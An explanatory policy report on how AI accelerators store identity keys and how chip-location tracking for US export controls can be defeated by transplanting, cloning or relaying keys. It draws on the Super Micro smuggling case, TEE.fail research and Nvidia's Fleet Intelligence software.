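# Where AI accelerators keep their identity keys, and how each location can be separated from the computing chip

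## Why chip tracking depends on an identity key

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China since 2022, and enforcing those restrictions requires knowing where a chip is long after its sale. The idea of chip tracking is to have the hardware help. Each accelerator holds a unique secret key, which it uses to answer a question sent over the network. The time it takes to answer limits how far away the key can be. However, this locates only the key, while the export rules are meant to control the chip that does the computing. A manufacturer can put the key inside the computing chip, in a separate security chip, in the small computer that administers the server, or in a memory chip on the circuit board. That choice determines how easily an owner can leave the key at the approved address and run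 the computing chip somewhere else.

Enforcement so far has relied mostly on paperwork and physical inspections. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. They did not name the company that built the servers. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) identifies Liaw as a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, Chang as a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun as a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with the investigators.

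The Justice Department set out the allegations in a press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia, posing as the end user, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly put thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the real ones should have been. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

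Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The claims against the other two men remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was set for 2 November 2026 and Chang was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

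If the account is right, the deception needed very little skill, because only a sticker tied the paperwork to a particular machine. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors should check that equipment runs and look for signs of tampering on the labels. These checks would expose an empty shell but might miss a working server whose expensive parts someone had swapped for cheap ones. They also take a lot of labour, which is why Avellar and Grunewald reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, and they can now also be faked with synthetic footage.

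Asking a machine for its serial number over the network does not help much, because anyone who knows the number can repeat it, and the server's owner controls the software that would report it. Mobile networks use this method to block stolen phones. Each handset sends a unique number, and the network rejects handsets whose numbers are on a list of stolen phones. A cryptographic key is better than a serial number because its holder can prove possession of the key without revealing it.

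### Die, package, module, board

News reports use "chip" for several different objects, which need to be distinguished here. A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. The computing die does the arithmetic for AI models, and it is the part smugglers want. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them electrically to the outside. In Nvidia's H100, one of the restricted products in the Super Micro case, the package holds a computing die and stacks of memory dies beside it. A module is the removable unit that carries the package, usually with power circuitry and a few small auxiliary chips. The board is the larger circuit board that the module plugs into, though in some products the package is soldered directly to the board. A typical H100 server has eight modules on one board, plus ordinary processors, network cards and a management computer.

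An owner can take this assembly apart at any level, but the effort varies widely. Unplugging a module is routine maintenance, removing a package from its board takes workshop skills, and reaching a single circuit inside a die takes a laboratory. A key stored elsewhere on the board is therefore easier to separate from the computing chip than a key inside the computing die, even if both produce equally valid responses to an outside query.

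### Keys, certificates and attestation

A digital signature scheme starts from a pair of matching numbers, a private key *s* that the holder keeps secret and a public key *p* that anyone may have. Two operations go with them:

- Sign(*s*, *m*) takes the private key and a message *m* and produces a signature *σ*.
- Verify(*p*, *m*, *σ*) takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no.

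A signature scheme is secure if nobody without *s* can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. An accelerator's identity key is a private key like *s*, and it proves which unit is answering as long as only one unit has it.

A verifier still needs to know that a given public key belongs to a genuine accelerator. A certificate is a short statement, signed by someone the verifier trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. In practice, the manufacturer keeps one heavily guarded root key, uses it to sign the keys of its factories or product lines, and uses those keys to sign the keys of individual devices. This series of signatures is called the certificate chain. The chain isn't secret, so an owner can copy all of it and present it from any computer, but the copy is useless without the private key that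 matches the last certificate.

In attestation, the verifier sends the device a challenge, which is a random number never used before. The device signs the challenge together with a description of itself, which normally includes its identity and digests (short fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded. Because each challenge is new, a recorded answer to an earlier one won't be accepted.

The private key has to survive power cuts and be out of reach of ordinary software, so many designs store it, or a secret seed from which the device recomputes it, in fuses. These are tiny elements on the die that the factory writes once and nobody can reset. A small block of hardware and unchangeable start-up code reads the fuses and guards the key. Engineers call this block the root of trust, meaning that the rest of the device relies on it to be correct and cannot check it. If a flaw in it leaks the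 key, the device's answers no longer prove which unit gave them, even though the certificates remain valid.

### One tracking check, step by step

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the most developed proposal for civilian chip tracking. The steps below largely follow that paper, but the example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company has declared that an accelerator is at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore.

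1. A registry lists the accelerator: an identifier, the buyer and the declared site. It also needs the unit's public key, or some other way to match the identifier to a certificate.
2. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, in this case Singapore, draws a fresh random challenge, sends it to the accelerator and starts its clock.
3. The accelerator signs the challenge with its identity key and returns the signature with its certificate chain.
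4. The landmark server stops its clock, checks the signature and the chain, and compares the identity with the registry entry.
5. The elapsed time gives an upper limit on distance.

If the round trip took time *T* and signals travel at speed *v*, the key is at most *d* = *vT*/2 away. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows 100 kilometres, and an answer after 3 milliseconds means the key is within 300 kilometres of Singapore. Even on the most cautious assumption, that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 450 kilometres. Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would need about 20 milliseconds through fibre or 13 through a vacuum, so the accelerator's key is not in China.

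Congestion, detours and the time the device spends computing its signature can only lengthen *T*, which makes the key look farther away than it is. An honest owner with a slow connection may therefore fail to prove a true claim, but a dishonest owner cannot shorten the physical path. This is the main reason to prefer timing to satellite positioning, which is accurate to a few metres but can be faked with about $200 of equipment, by IAPS's estimate. Timing methods are much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. They also become less safe when a verifier tries to make them more precise by assuming typical internet delays instead of the physical limit, because an owner with a private fibre line can respond faster than is typical.

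The coarseness of the location estimate hardly matters for export control, because the question is usually which side of a border the chip is on. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and, unlike visits, not invasive. They add that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or boxed in a warehouse.

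The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed at step 3, because a non-working server can't sign anything. This makes the check better than stickers, but smugglers can infer from it that a better decoy must be able to sign with the key. The check establishes only that something able to sign with this key was within a certain distance of Singapore at that moment. The signer need not have been at the address that answered, since equipment there could forward the challenge elsewhere, though the clock would register the added delay. The inference that the computing die was in the same place as the key depends entirely on how firmly the hardware ties them together.

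### The adversary is the owner

Device identity mostly protects owners. A company wants to know that an intruder has not replaced the firmware on its servers, so it has good reason to keep the keys inside them safe. Tracking instead checks the owner, who also holds the hardware. An owner trying to evade tracking wants the registered identity to keep responding from the declared site while the computing die runs in another country. Shipping the whole server away would not work, because the registered accelerator would then stop responding or respond too slowly, and either would be reason to investigate.

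Such an owner has advantages that an ordinary hacker lacks. It possesses the equipment lawfully and can open it in private, without alarms or time pressure. It controls the server's power, network and software, and it can sacrifice a few units to learn how they work. It can also fund the effort. The purchases alleged in the Super Micro case came to $2.5 billion worth of servers, and 0.1% of that sum, $2.5 million, would pay for a good deal of laboratory time.

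A smuggler also faces constraints that are easy to overlook when reading about a single broken chip. The computing die has to work after the attack. The method has to succeed on hundreds or thousands of units, and each missing unit needs its own decoy that can pass a challenge whenever one arrives. The key figure is therefore the attack's cost per accelerator, compared with the accelerator's price of tens of thousands of dollars. A flaw that takes a year to find but then lets software extract the keys is far more useful to a smuggler than a delicate operation that a specialist must repeat on every die.

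IAPS expected timing checks and a central registry to make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries. That seems plausible for closely supervised companies. For a well-funded smuggling network, it holds only if separating the key from the die is expensive, which depends on the product. Avellar and Grunewald set a lower standard, which is probably the right one for export control. They consider a check worth having if it makes evasion costlier, even if evasion remains possible.

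### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's announcement

The US may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted at length in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department chooses the method, and either periodic on-site audits or location checks over the network would qualify, so a chip could comply without anyone ever challenging an identity key. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, fairly points out that periodic audits need not be surprise audits.

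The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since claimed that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his claim from an MIT Technology Review interview. There is no written record of what Nvidia's representatives said, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

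The bill would become law through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

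On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from Congress about diverted chips. Nvidia says customers can use the software to "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (Mint, *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*). Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The new requirement does not cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery.

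## Transplanting, cloning and relaying: three ways to separate identity from computation

An owner can run the computing die in China and still answer checks of the registered identity from Johor by moving a part, copying the key or forwarding the messages.

Transplanting means removing the part that holds the identity key and installing it in other equipment. If that part is a small security chip on the accelerator's module, the owner could move it to a decoy that stays at the declared site to pass the checks, then ship the rest of the module abroad.

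Cloning means extracting the private key and using a copy of it in other equipment. Once the owner has the key, an ordinary computer can sign with it. The original chip usually keeps its key and continues to work.

Relaying leaves the key next to the computing die. The decoy receives the challenge, forwards it over a network to the genuine accelerator abroad, and passes the signature back. This requires software and a connection, but nobody has to open the hardware.

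| | Transplanting | Cloning | Relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the key leave its chip? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the original chip still hold it? | Yes, inside the decoy | Yes, unless extraction destroys the chip | Yes, abroad with the computing die |
| Does each answer have to travel from abroad? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the owner repeat one success cheaply? | Rarely, because each unit needs the same handwork | Only if the extraction method is cheap | Yes, the same software serves every unit |

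Cloning is worse if the owner obtains a key higher up the certificate chain, such as one that a factory uses to sign device keys. The owner could then create a new key and issue a certificate for it in the name of any registered accelerator. A registry that stores each unit's public key would reject the new key, but one that stores only serial numbers would accept it.

### Three conditions for success

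To deceive a tracking scheme and still profit from the chip, the owner needs all of the following:

1. A valid answer, signed with the registered key, comes back from the declared site.
2. The answer arrives within the time limit.
3. The computing die still works without the part left behind.

The difficulty in transplanting a security chip is keeping the die working without it. If the die runs normally, the owner loses nothing by removing the chip. If the die needs a security chip to start, the owner must find a substitute, perhaps from a scrapped accelerator, and whether this works depends on whether the die accepts any genuine chip or only its own. When the key is inside the computing die, transplanting is impossible, because moving the key means moving the die. Nvidia says its Blackwell GPUs work this way, with a private signing key that is fused into the silicon at the factory and never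 exposed to software, firmware or the host system.

The hard part of cloning is extracting the key, which may mean attacking the silicon itself if the key is fused. Damage matters only if it reaches the computing die, so an owner can destroy a separate security chip during extraction if the die runs without it. Two devices with the same key would reveal the cloning if both answered at once from different countries, but the owner can prevent the one abroad from answering.

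A relay automatically meets the conditions on identity and working order because it uses a genuine, intact accelerator, so only the time limit can stop it. One defence therefore can't replace the other, because guarding the key better doesn't stop a relay and tightening the time limit doesn't stop a transplanted chip.

### How distance exposes a relay

Rearranging the formula from the Johor example, *d* = *vT*/2, gives the minimum round-trip time between the landmark server and a key at distance *d*. This time is *T* = 2*d*/*v*, which in fibre is one millisecond for every 100 kilometres between them.

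If the landmark server accepts only answers that arrive within 5 milliseconds, the key must be within 500 kilometres of it, even if signing takes no time. If the smuggler keeps the key and the die together 2,500 kilometres away and relays the challenge, the answer takes at least 25 milliseconds, so the relay fails. A private fibre line would not help, because 25 milliseconds is already the time for a straight cable without congestion. Even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would take almost 17 milliseconds.

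A transplanted or cloned key passes the same check easily, because the key is in fact nearby and the measurement is correct. If the decoy is 50 kilometres from the landmark server, the signal spends half a millisecond on the fibre, as it would with an honest accelerator at that distance.

Relays over short distances also pass. IAPS gives the example of Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland. Forwarding a challenge between the two cities adds about a millisecond. IAPS estimates that renting a private fibre on that route costs roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Spread over a thousand accelerators, even the higher figure is only $117 per accelerator per month, a tiny fraction of the chip's price.

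The limit therefore has to be set for each location. Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao are about 600 kilometres apart. A 5-millisecond limit measured from Seoul rules out Qingdao if the signal travels through fibre, but not if it travels by radio at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which would allow 750 kilometres. Ruling out Qingdao in both cases would require a limit below 4 milliseconds.

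This strictness makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. IAPS tried the vacuum-speed limit on real network measurements and thought it might fail to confirm a true location in more than half of cases. In that data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A slow answer is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. The sensible rule, which IAPS also proposes, is to treat the chip's location as unproven after a slow answer and require the owner to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

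The bound also holds only if the landmark server is honest. An owner who takes control of one can make it report whatever time the owner chooses, without touching the accelerator. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmark servers moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. IAPS warns that servers within an adversary's physical reach are the most exposed. This is a reason to keep them out of restricted countries, even though nearby servers give more precise estimates.

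### The time a GPU needs to sign

The calculation so far leaves out the time a GPU needs to produce a signature. If that time is long or irregular, it can obscure the few milliseconds that the signal spends in the fibre.

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum, a user outlines the process on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The verifier's random number goes to Nvidia's management software and then to the driver, the program through which the server controls the GPU. The driver asks a small processor on the GPU for signed measurements of its firmware. The verifier then checks the answer and compares the measurements with reference values.

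The landmark server can collect the certificates before starting the clock, because they are the same each time, and can check the signature after stopping it. The timed part still includes the trip through the management software, the driver and the GPU's own processor. The forum user doesn't say how long these steps take, and the times probably vary with GPU model, firmware version and load. A regulator would need measurements covering all these variations before setting a time limit.

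The effect on the bound is easy to work out. Let *s* be the time from the challenge's arrival at the server to the signature's departure, and let *w* be everything else that slows the exchange, such as congestion. Then

*T* = 2*d*/*v* + *s* + *w*.

If the landmark server knows that *s* is never shorter than some minimum *s*₀, it can subtract that minimum, and the bound becomes

*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *s*₀)/2.

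If signing took between 40 and 70 milliseconds, to use invented figures, no genuine GPU could meet a 5-millisecond limit, even from the next room. The regulator would have to choose between two kinds of limit.

A limit of 75 milliseconds, allowing 70 for signing and 5 for travel, would let honest owners pass nearly every time. But signing can take as little as 40 milliseconds, which leaves 35 for travel, so the key could be up to 3,500 kilometres away. The 30-millisecond spread in signing times adds 3,000 kilometres to the original bound. The relay over 2,500 kilometres would pass whenever the GPU signs in 50 milliseconds or less.

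A strict limit of 45 milliseconds, the minimum signing time plus 5 milliseconds for travel, would restore the 500-kilometre bound. The relay needs at least 65 milliseconds, so it would always fail. An honest owner's GPU would usually fail too, because it would have to sign in close to its minimum time, but the landmark server can send many challenges and accept the location if even one answer arrives in time. If one attempt in ten is fast enough and the attempts are independent, an honest owner who receives 50 challenges has about a 0.5% chance of failing them all.

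A slow GPU doesn't ruin the method, and an irregular one mostly just makes it take longer. The main risk is that the regulator overestimates the GPU's minimum signing time. If the owner can make it sign faster than that, perhaps by changing its clock speed or replacing slow host software, they gain 100 kilometres of leeway for every millisecond saved.

A protocol could avoid timing the signature by timing a quick exchange of random bits instead and having the device sign a record of the exchange afterwards. This is safe only if the quick replies depend on a secret inside the key holder. Otherwise, the decoy could give those replies itself and forward only the untimed signature request to the key holder.

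### Parno's cuckoo attack

Relaying is an old problem for security chips. Parno (2008) described it in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip that stores keys and signs statements about a computer's software. Many computers already contained a TPM, and earlier research had shown how to use one to verify the software running on a machine. Parno pointed out that users had no standard way to establish trust in the TPM of the particular machine in front of them.

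He called the trick the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. A user asks the local computer to prove that its software is clean. Malware on that computer intercepts the request and forwards it to a second machine, which belongs to the attacker and has its own TPM. That TPM returns a genuine certificate and a correctly signed report of clean software. The malware passes both to the user, whose signature checks succeed even though the report describes the attacker's machine.

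Parno modeled the problem formally, with rules for when a user may trust a person, a computer or a security chip. He used the model to identify several possible solutions but found none fully satisfying.

Chip tracking differs from this setting in two useful ways. Parno's attacker could use any genuine TPM because the user did not know which one to expect. With a registry of public keys, a reply from another accelerator would be signed with the wrong key, so the smuggler has to relay to the registered unit itself. The landmark server also times the reply, which reveals a relay across a continent much more reliably than one to a machine in the same building.

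In another way tracking is harder. Parno's attacker had to get malware onto the victim's machine, whereas a smuggler can install the relay openly.

Engineers are still working on how to prevent relay attacks. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, criticises a proposal for attesting a device while it sets up an encrypted connection. The proposal includes a value meant to tie the signed report to that connection. According to the draft, this does not prevent relay attacks because the value contains no shared secret. Adding one could prove that the device that signed the report is also the device at the end of the connection, but it would not show how far away that device is. A decoy that forwards every message unchanged delivers exactly the bits a nearby accelerator would have sent, so it can be detected only by the delay.

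### TEE.fail: a stolen processor key and a borrowed GPU

Research on confidential computing provides the clearest recent demonstration of both cloning and relaying. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let customers run programs on somebody else's server without trusting its administrator. The processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory it encrypts, and signs an attestation to prove that it is doing so. Intel has two versions, SGX for parts of programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share a physical server. AMD's version is SEV-SNP.

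Nvidia's GPUs have a similar feature, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that it works only with a protected virtual machine, which the server's main processor provides through a technology such as TDX or SEV. A flaw in an Intel processor can therefore undermine claims about an Nvidia GPU.

Two earlier attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used an interposer, a small piece of hardware placed between the processor and its memory that gives the attacker access to the traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, describes both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4, an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap took under $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes. The researchers obtained a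 signing key and forged SGX attestations that Intel's own verification library accepted. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received the secret seed that its members share.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, in *TEE.fail*. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work, and they judged that a hobbyist could build it from second-hand parts. They attacked a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 processor, and the attack required physical access to both.

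The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same encrypted text, so an observer who cannot read the data can still recognise when it repeats. Chuang and colleagues say Intel accepted this weakness in order to protect more memory. Its earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version had to cover up to a terabyte.

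The researchers recovered the provisioning certification key from the Intel machine, which was fully updated and rated as trusted by Intel's system. This key is one step above the ordinary attestation keys in the certificate chain. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without a TEE. In chip-tracking terms, they had cloned the processor's identity.

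The AMD result was more limited. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key AMD's processor uses to attest to its identity. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* mentions keys from both companies' systems in one sentence, which makes the results sound more alike than they were.

The GPU result is the most relevant for tracking. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and passed it off as their own. Two applications then accepted their machine as protected by Nvidia's confidential computing, although its workloads ran without any TEE. A genuine GPU elsewhere produced the attestation, and the researchers didn't extract a key from it, so this part of the attack was a relay, like Parno's cuckoo attack.

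In Nvidia's system, the verifier receives a signed report from the GPU and measurements from the main processor's TEE. The GPU's signature shows that the GPU is genuine, but the claim that it is attached to this server seems to rest on the protected software that gathered the evidence. The attack worked because the attackers could forge the processor's half of the evidence, which left nothing reliable to connect the GPU to the server.

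Chuang and colleagues attacked the privacy of cloud services and did not test a location check. They report no distance or delay between the two computers. If a landmark server had timed the GPU's own answer against a strict limit, an answer relayed from far away would still have arrived late. But the designers of a tracking scheme might save effort by having software in the server's TEE time the GPU locally and report the result. An owner with a stolen processor key could forge that report, including the time. The landmark server should therefore do the timing itself and check the GPU's own signature.

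A design that keeps the accelerator's identity key in the main processor's TEE would be even weaker. IAPS mentions such a scheme by Jiang and colleagues, with an SGX environment on both the tracked machine and the landmark server. TEE.fail shows that an owner could extract keys from a TEE without attacking Intel's attestation system, since the researchers also took a private key directly from the SGX software of a node in the Secret network. If routine work took 45 minutes per machine, as in WireTap, one technician could process a thousand servers in about 750 hours, or 19 working weeks.

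Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) cannot alter the encryption in current processors. They record no reply from Nvidia. Sardar (2026) lists WireTap and TEE.fail as having no CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track known flaws.

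The companies' position is reasonable for customers who rent servers in guarded data centres, but it does not help against smugglers. A regulator that used these processors for tracking would be relying on something their makers have explicitly declined to promise.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that TEE users protect themselves by checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Several blockchain projects have started to do so. This remedy is circular for chip tracking, because the attestation is supposed to establish where the hardware is.

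## The identity keys inside a current AI server, and which ones tracking uses

A current AI server holds many identity keys besides those in its GPUs. Manufacturers put one in almost every part that runs its own firmware, so the owner can check each part for tampering. All these keys can produce signatures traceable to a well-known company, but only the key in the GPU die necessarily moves with the computing die.

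The table lists the main identities in recent Nvidia systems. An external root of trust is a separate security chip that checks another part's firmware and holds its own key. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the small computer that administers the server. A data-processing card is a network card with its own processors. A switch tray is a slide-in unit whose chips connect the GPUs in a rack.

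| Part | Who certifies its key | What a valid signature identifies |
|---|---|---|
| GPU die | Nvidia | One GPU and the firmware it has loaded |
| External root of trust | Nvidia | One security chip and the firmware it reports on |
| TPM in a switch tray | Nvidia for the signing key, the TPM's maker for a second key | One TPM and, by assumption, the tray around it |
| BMC | Usually the maker of the motherboard | The management computer and its firmware |
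| Network card (ConnectX-7, -8 and -9) | Nvidia | One card and its firmware |
| Data-processing card (BlueField-3) | Nvidia, though customers can add certificates | One card and the firmware it loaded at its last start |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | Nvidia | One switch chip and its firmware |
| Main processor | Intel or AMD | One processor and the protected software it runs |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a root of trust on the GPU die that verifies the GPU's identity with a fused key. According to the paper, the motherboard's maker is responsible for proving that the BMC, the server's management computer, is authentic. Two servers with identical GPUs may therefore have BMCs that different companies vouch for.

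A signature that describes one part of a server can be produced by a different part. Nvidia's guide to attesting its network cards and switch chips, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, allows the root of trust to be either inside the device or in a separate security chip. When it is separate, the signature directly proves only that the security chip is present and working, so the verifier has to trust that the chip is still attached to the device it describes.

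A regulator could not add its own certificate to an external root of trust, because Nvidia supports only certificates that lead to Nvidia's root, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026). But Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* says customers can store additional certificate chains on the BlueField-3. A government could in principle use this to issue its own identity, though that identity would belong to a removable network card.

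The BlueField-3 also shows why a registry has to record the right certificate. Nvidia writes one certificate into write-protected memory during production. Each time the card starts, it generates two more, which contain digests of its hardware configuration and firmware, and it signs its measurements with the private key of the last one. The production certificate is safer to record, because the signing key may change after a firmware update, and a registry that had recorded that key could lose track of an honest owner's card.

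Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes two keys in a switch tray's TPM, neither of which identifies a GPU. The attestation key signs statements, and its certificate chain runs through the factory's key to an Nvidia root. The endorsement key has a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer and can only decrypt, so a verifier tests for it by encrypting a random value with the public key. Only the TPM with the matching private key can recover that value.

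Google fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, which identifies the hardware to the rest of Google's systems. Like Nvidia's external root of trust, Titan is a separate chip, so it might no longer be next to the accelerator. AMD builds a small security processor into its chips, including its accelerators, which is closer to the key in Nvidia's GPU die. A tracking law that covers several manufacturers would have to specify which part's identity must be checked, because "the chip's identity" could refer to any of these.

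### Which key each tracking proposal uses

The 2024 IAPS proposal behind the Johor example, by Brass and Aarne, relies on the unique key that manufacturers already embed in advanced AI chips for attestation, so it needs new software but no new parts.

Avellar and Grunewald build on that proposal and agree that the chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers. Yet their first implementation step is a firmware update that gives each chip a secret key, stored in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution" with a limited interface to the rest of the chip. This doesn't specify where the key is, because a TPM can be either a separate chip or a function inside a larger one. An owner might be able to leave a separate chip behind when moving the accelerator, and a firmware update can't add one to accelerators that customers already have.

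The choice also affects the cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Putting a new security chip on every module would add to these costs.

The scheme by Jiang and colleagues relies on the main processor instead, but TEE.fail has shown how an owner could steal keys from that processor. Of these options, the GPU's own key is the natural choice for tracking because it already exists and stays with the die.

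### What Fleet Intelligence checks

Fleet Intelligence, the software that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use, combines a check of the GPU's own key with information reported by the server's software. The operator installs a program called the agent on each server. The agent collects serial numbers, software versions, network addresses, and each GPU's temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's *Usage* explains that the agent logs in with a token stored on the server. The token is an ordinary software credential, so it identifies which customer account the reports belong to but provides no information about the hardware.

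For the identity check, the agent forwards the GPU's signed firmware measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs this check daily or on demand. The check therefore does much more than ask a server for its serial numbers.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verified answer contains. The answer includes the GPU's unique identifier and model, confirms that the GPU received the verifier's random number, and shows whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates and whether someone has enabled the GPU's debugging functions. It can also list identifiers for the GPU's physical links to switch chips, which might help an auditor notice that the GPU is no longer connected to its usual hardware. It does not state the GPU's location.

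The identity check covers only the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. For Hopper GPUs such as the H100, Fleet Intelligence offers monitoring and inventory but no attestation, so it can't cryptographically confirm a GPU's identity. Nvidia's attestation tools do support Hopper, so the chip isn't the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has already worked on H100s.

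Customers can verify a GPU without using Fleet Intelligence. Intel offers a service that collects evidence from the Nvidia driver and can check it without sending it to Nvidia's attestation service. Intel still gets the reference values for genuine firmware and the status of the certificates from Nvidia. A regulator could run its own verifier in the same way, but it would also depend on Nvidia for this information.

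### Where the reported location comes from

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the information a customer can download about each server. This includes the attestation results, serial numbers, a public internet address, a "compute zone" and a geolocation with city, country and coordinates. No field records how long a GPU took to answer a challenge.

The compute zone is a label that the operator supplies. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes it as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre or a country. Operators used to assign it on Nvidia's website, but the agent now passes on the operator's label from the server, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*.

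The geolocation could be better evidence, but Nvidia doesn't explain how it derives the coordinates. Many online services look up the public internet address in a database, which gives the approximate place where a company's traffic reaches the internet. That place may be far from the server. If Nvidia does the same, the coordinates are weak evidence of where a GPU is when its owner wants to hide it.

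Nvidia may be using a stronger method. Before the software's release, an Nvidia official described a feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. TRT World reported that it would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and appear first on Blackwell. Nvidia's announcement of the finished service describes attestation at length but doesn't mention measuring delays. The company could still be measuring them on its own servers and showing customers only the resulting coordinates.

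If so, it hasn't disclosed where those servers are, what delay it accepts, how often the method fails or, most importantly, which message it times. Timing a challenge that the GPU must sign would set an upper bound on how far the GPU's key is from the server, but timing the agent's ordinary traffic would only locate a computer running the agent. The service could then show a genuine GPU signature and a plausible location even though the two came from different places.

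Nvidia's *Configuration* shows that the operator can also change how often the agent reports inventory (every hour by default) and performs attestation (every 24 hours by default), or turn off either function. A missing report would presumably attract attention only if someone at Nvidia or the Commerce Department is obliged to follow it up. Nvidia hasn't said whether neoclouds must keep the default settings.

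Nvidia will sign the inventory report on request, which protects auditors from a customer who alters the file after downloading it. The signature doesn't make the contents more reliable, so if an operator enters a false compute zone, the auditor receives the false entry with a valid Nvidia signature.

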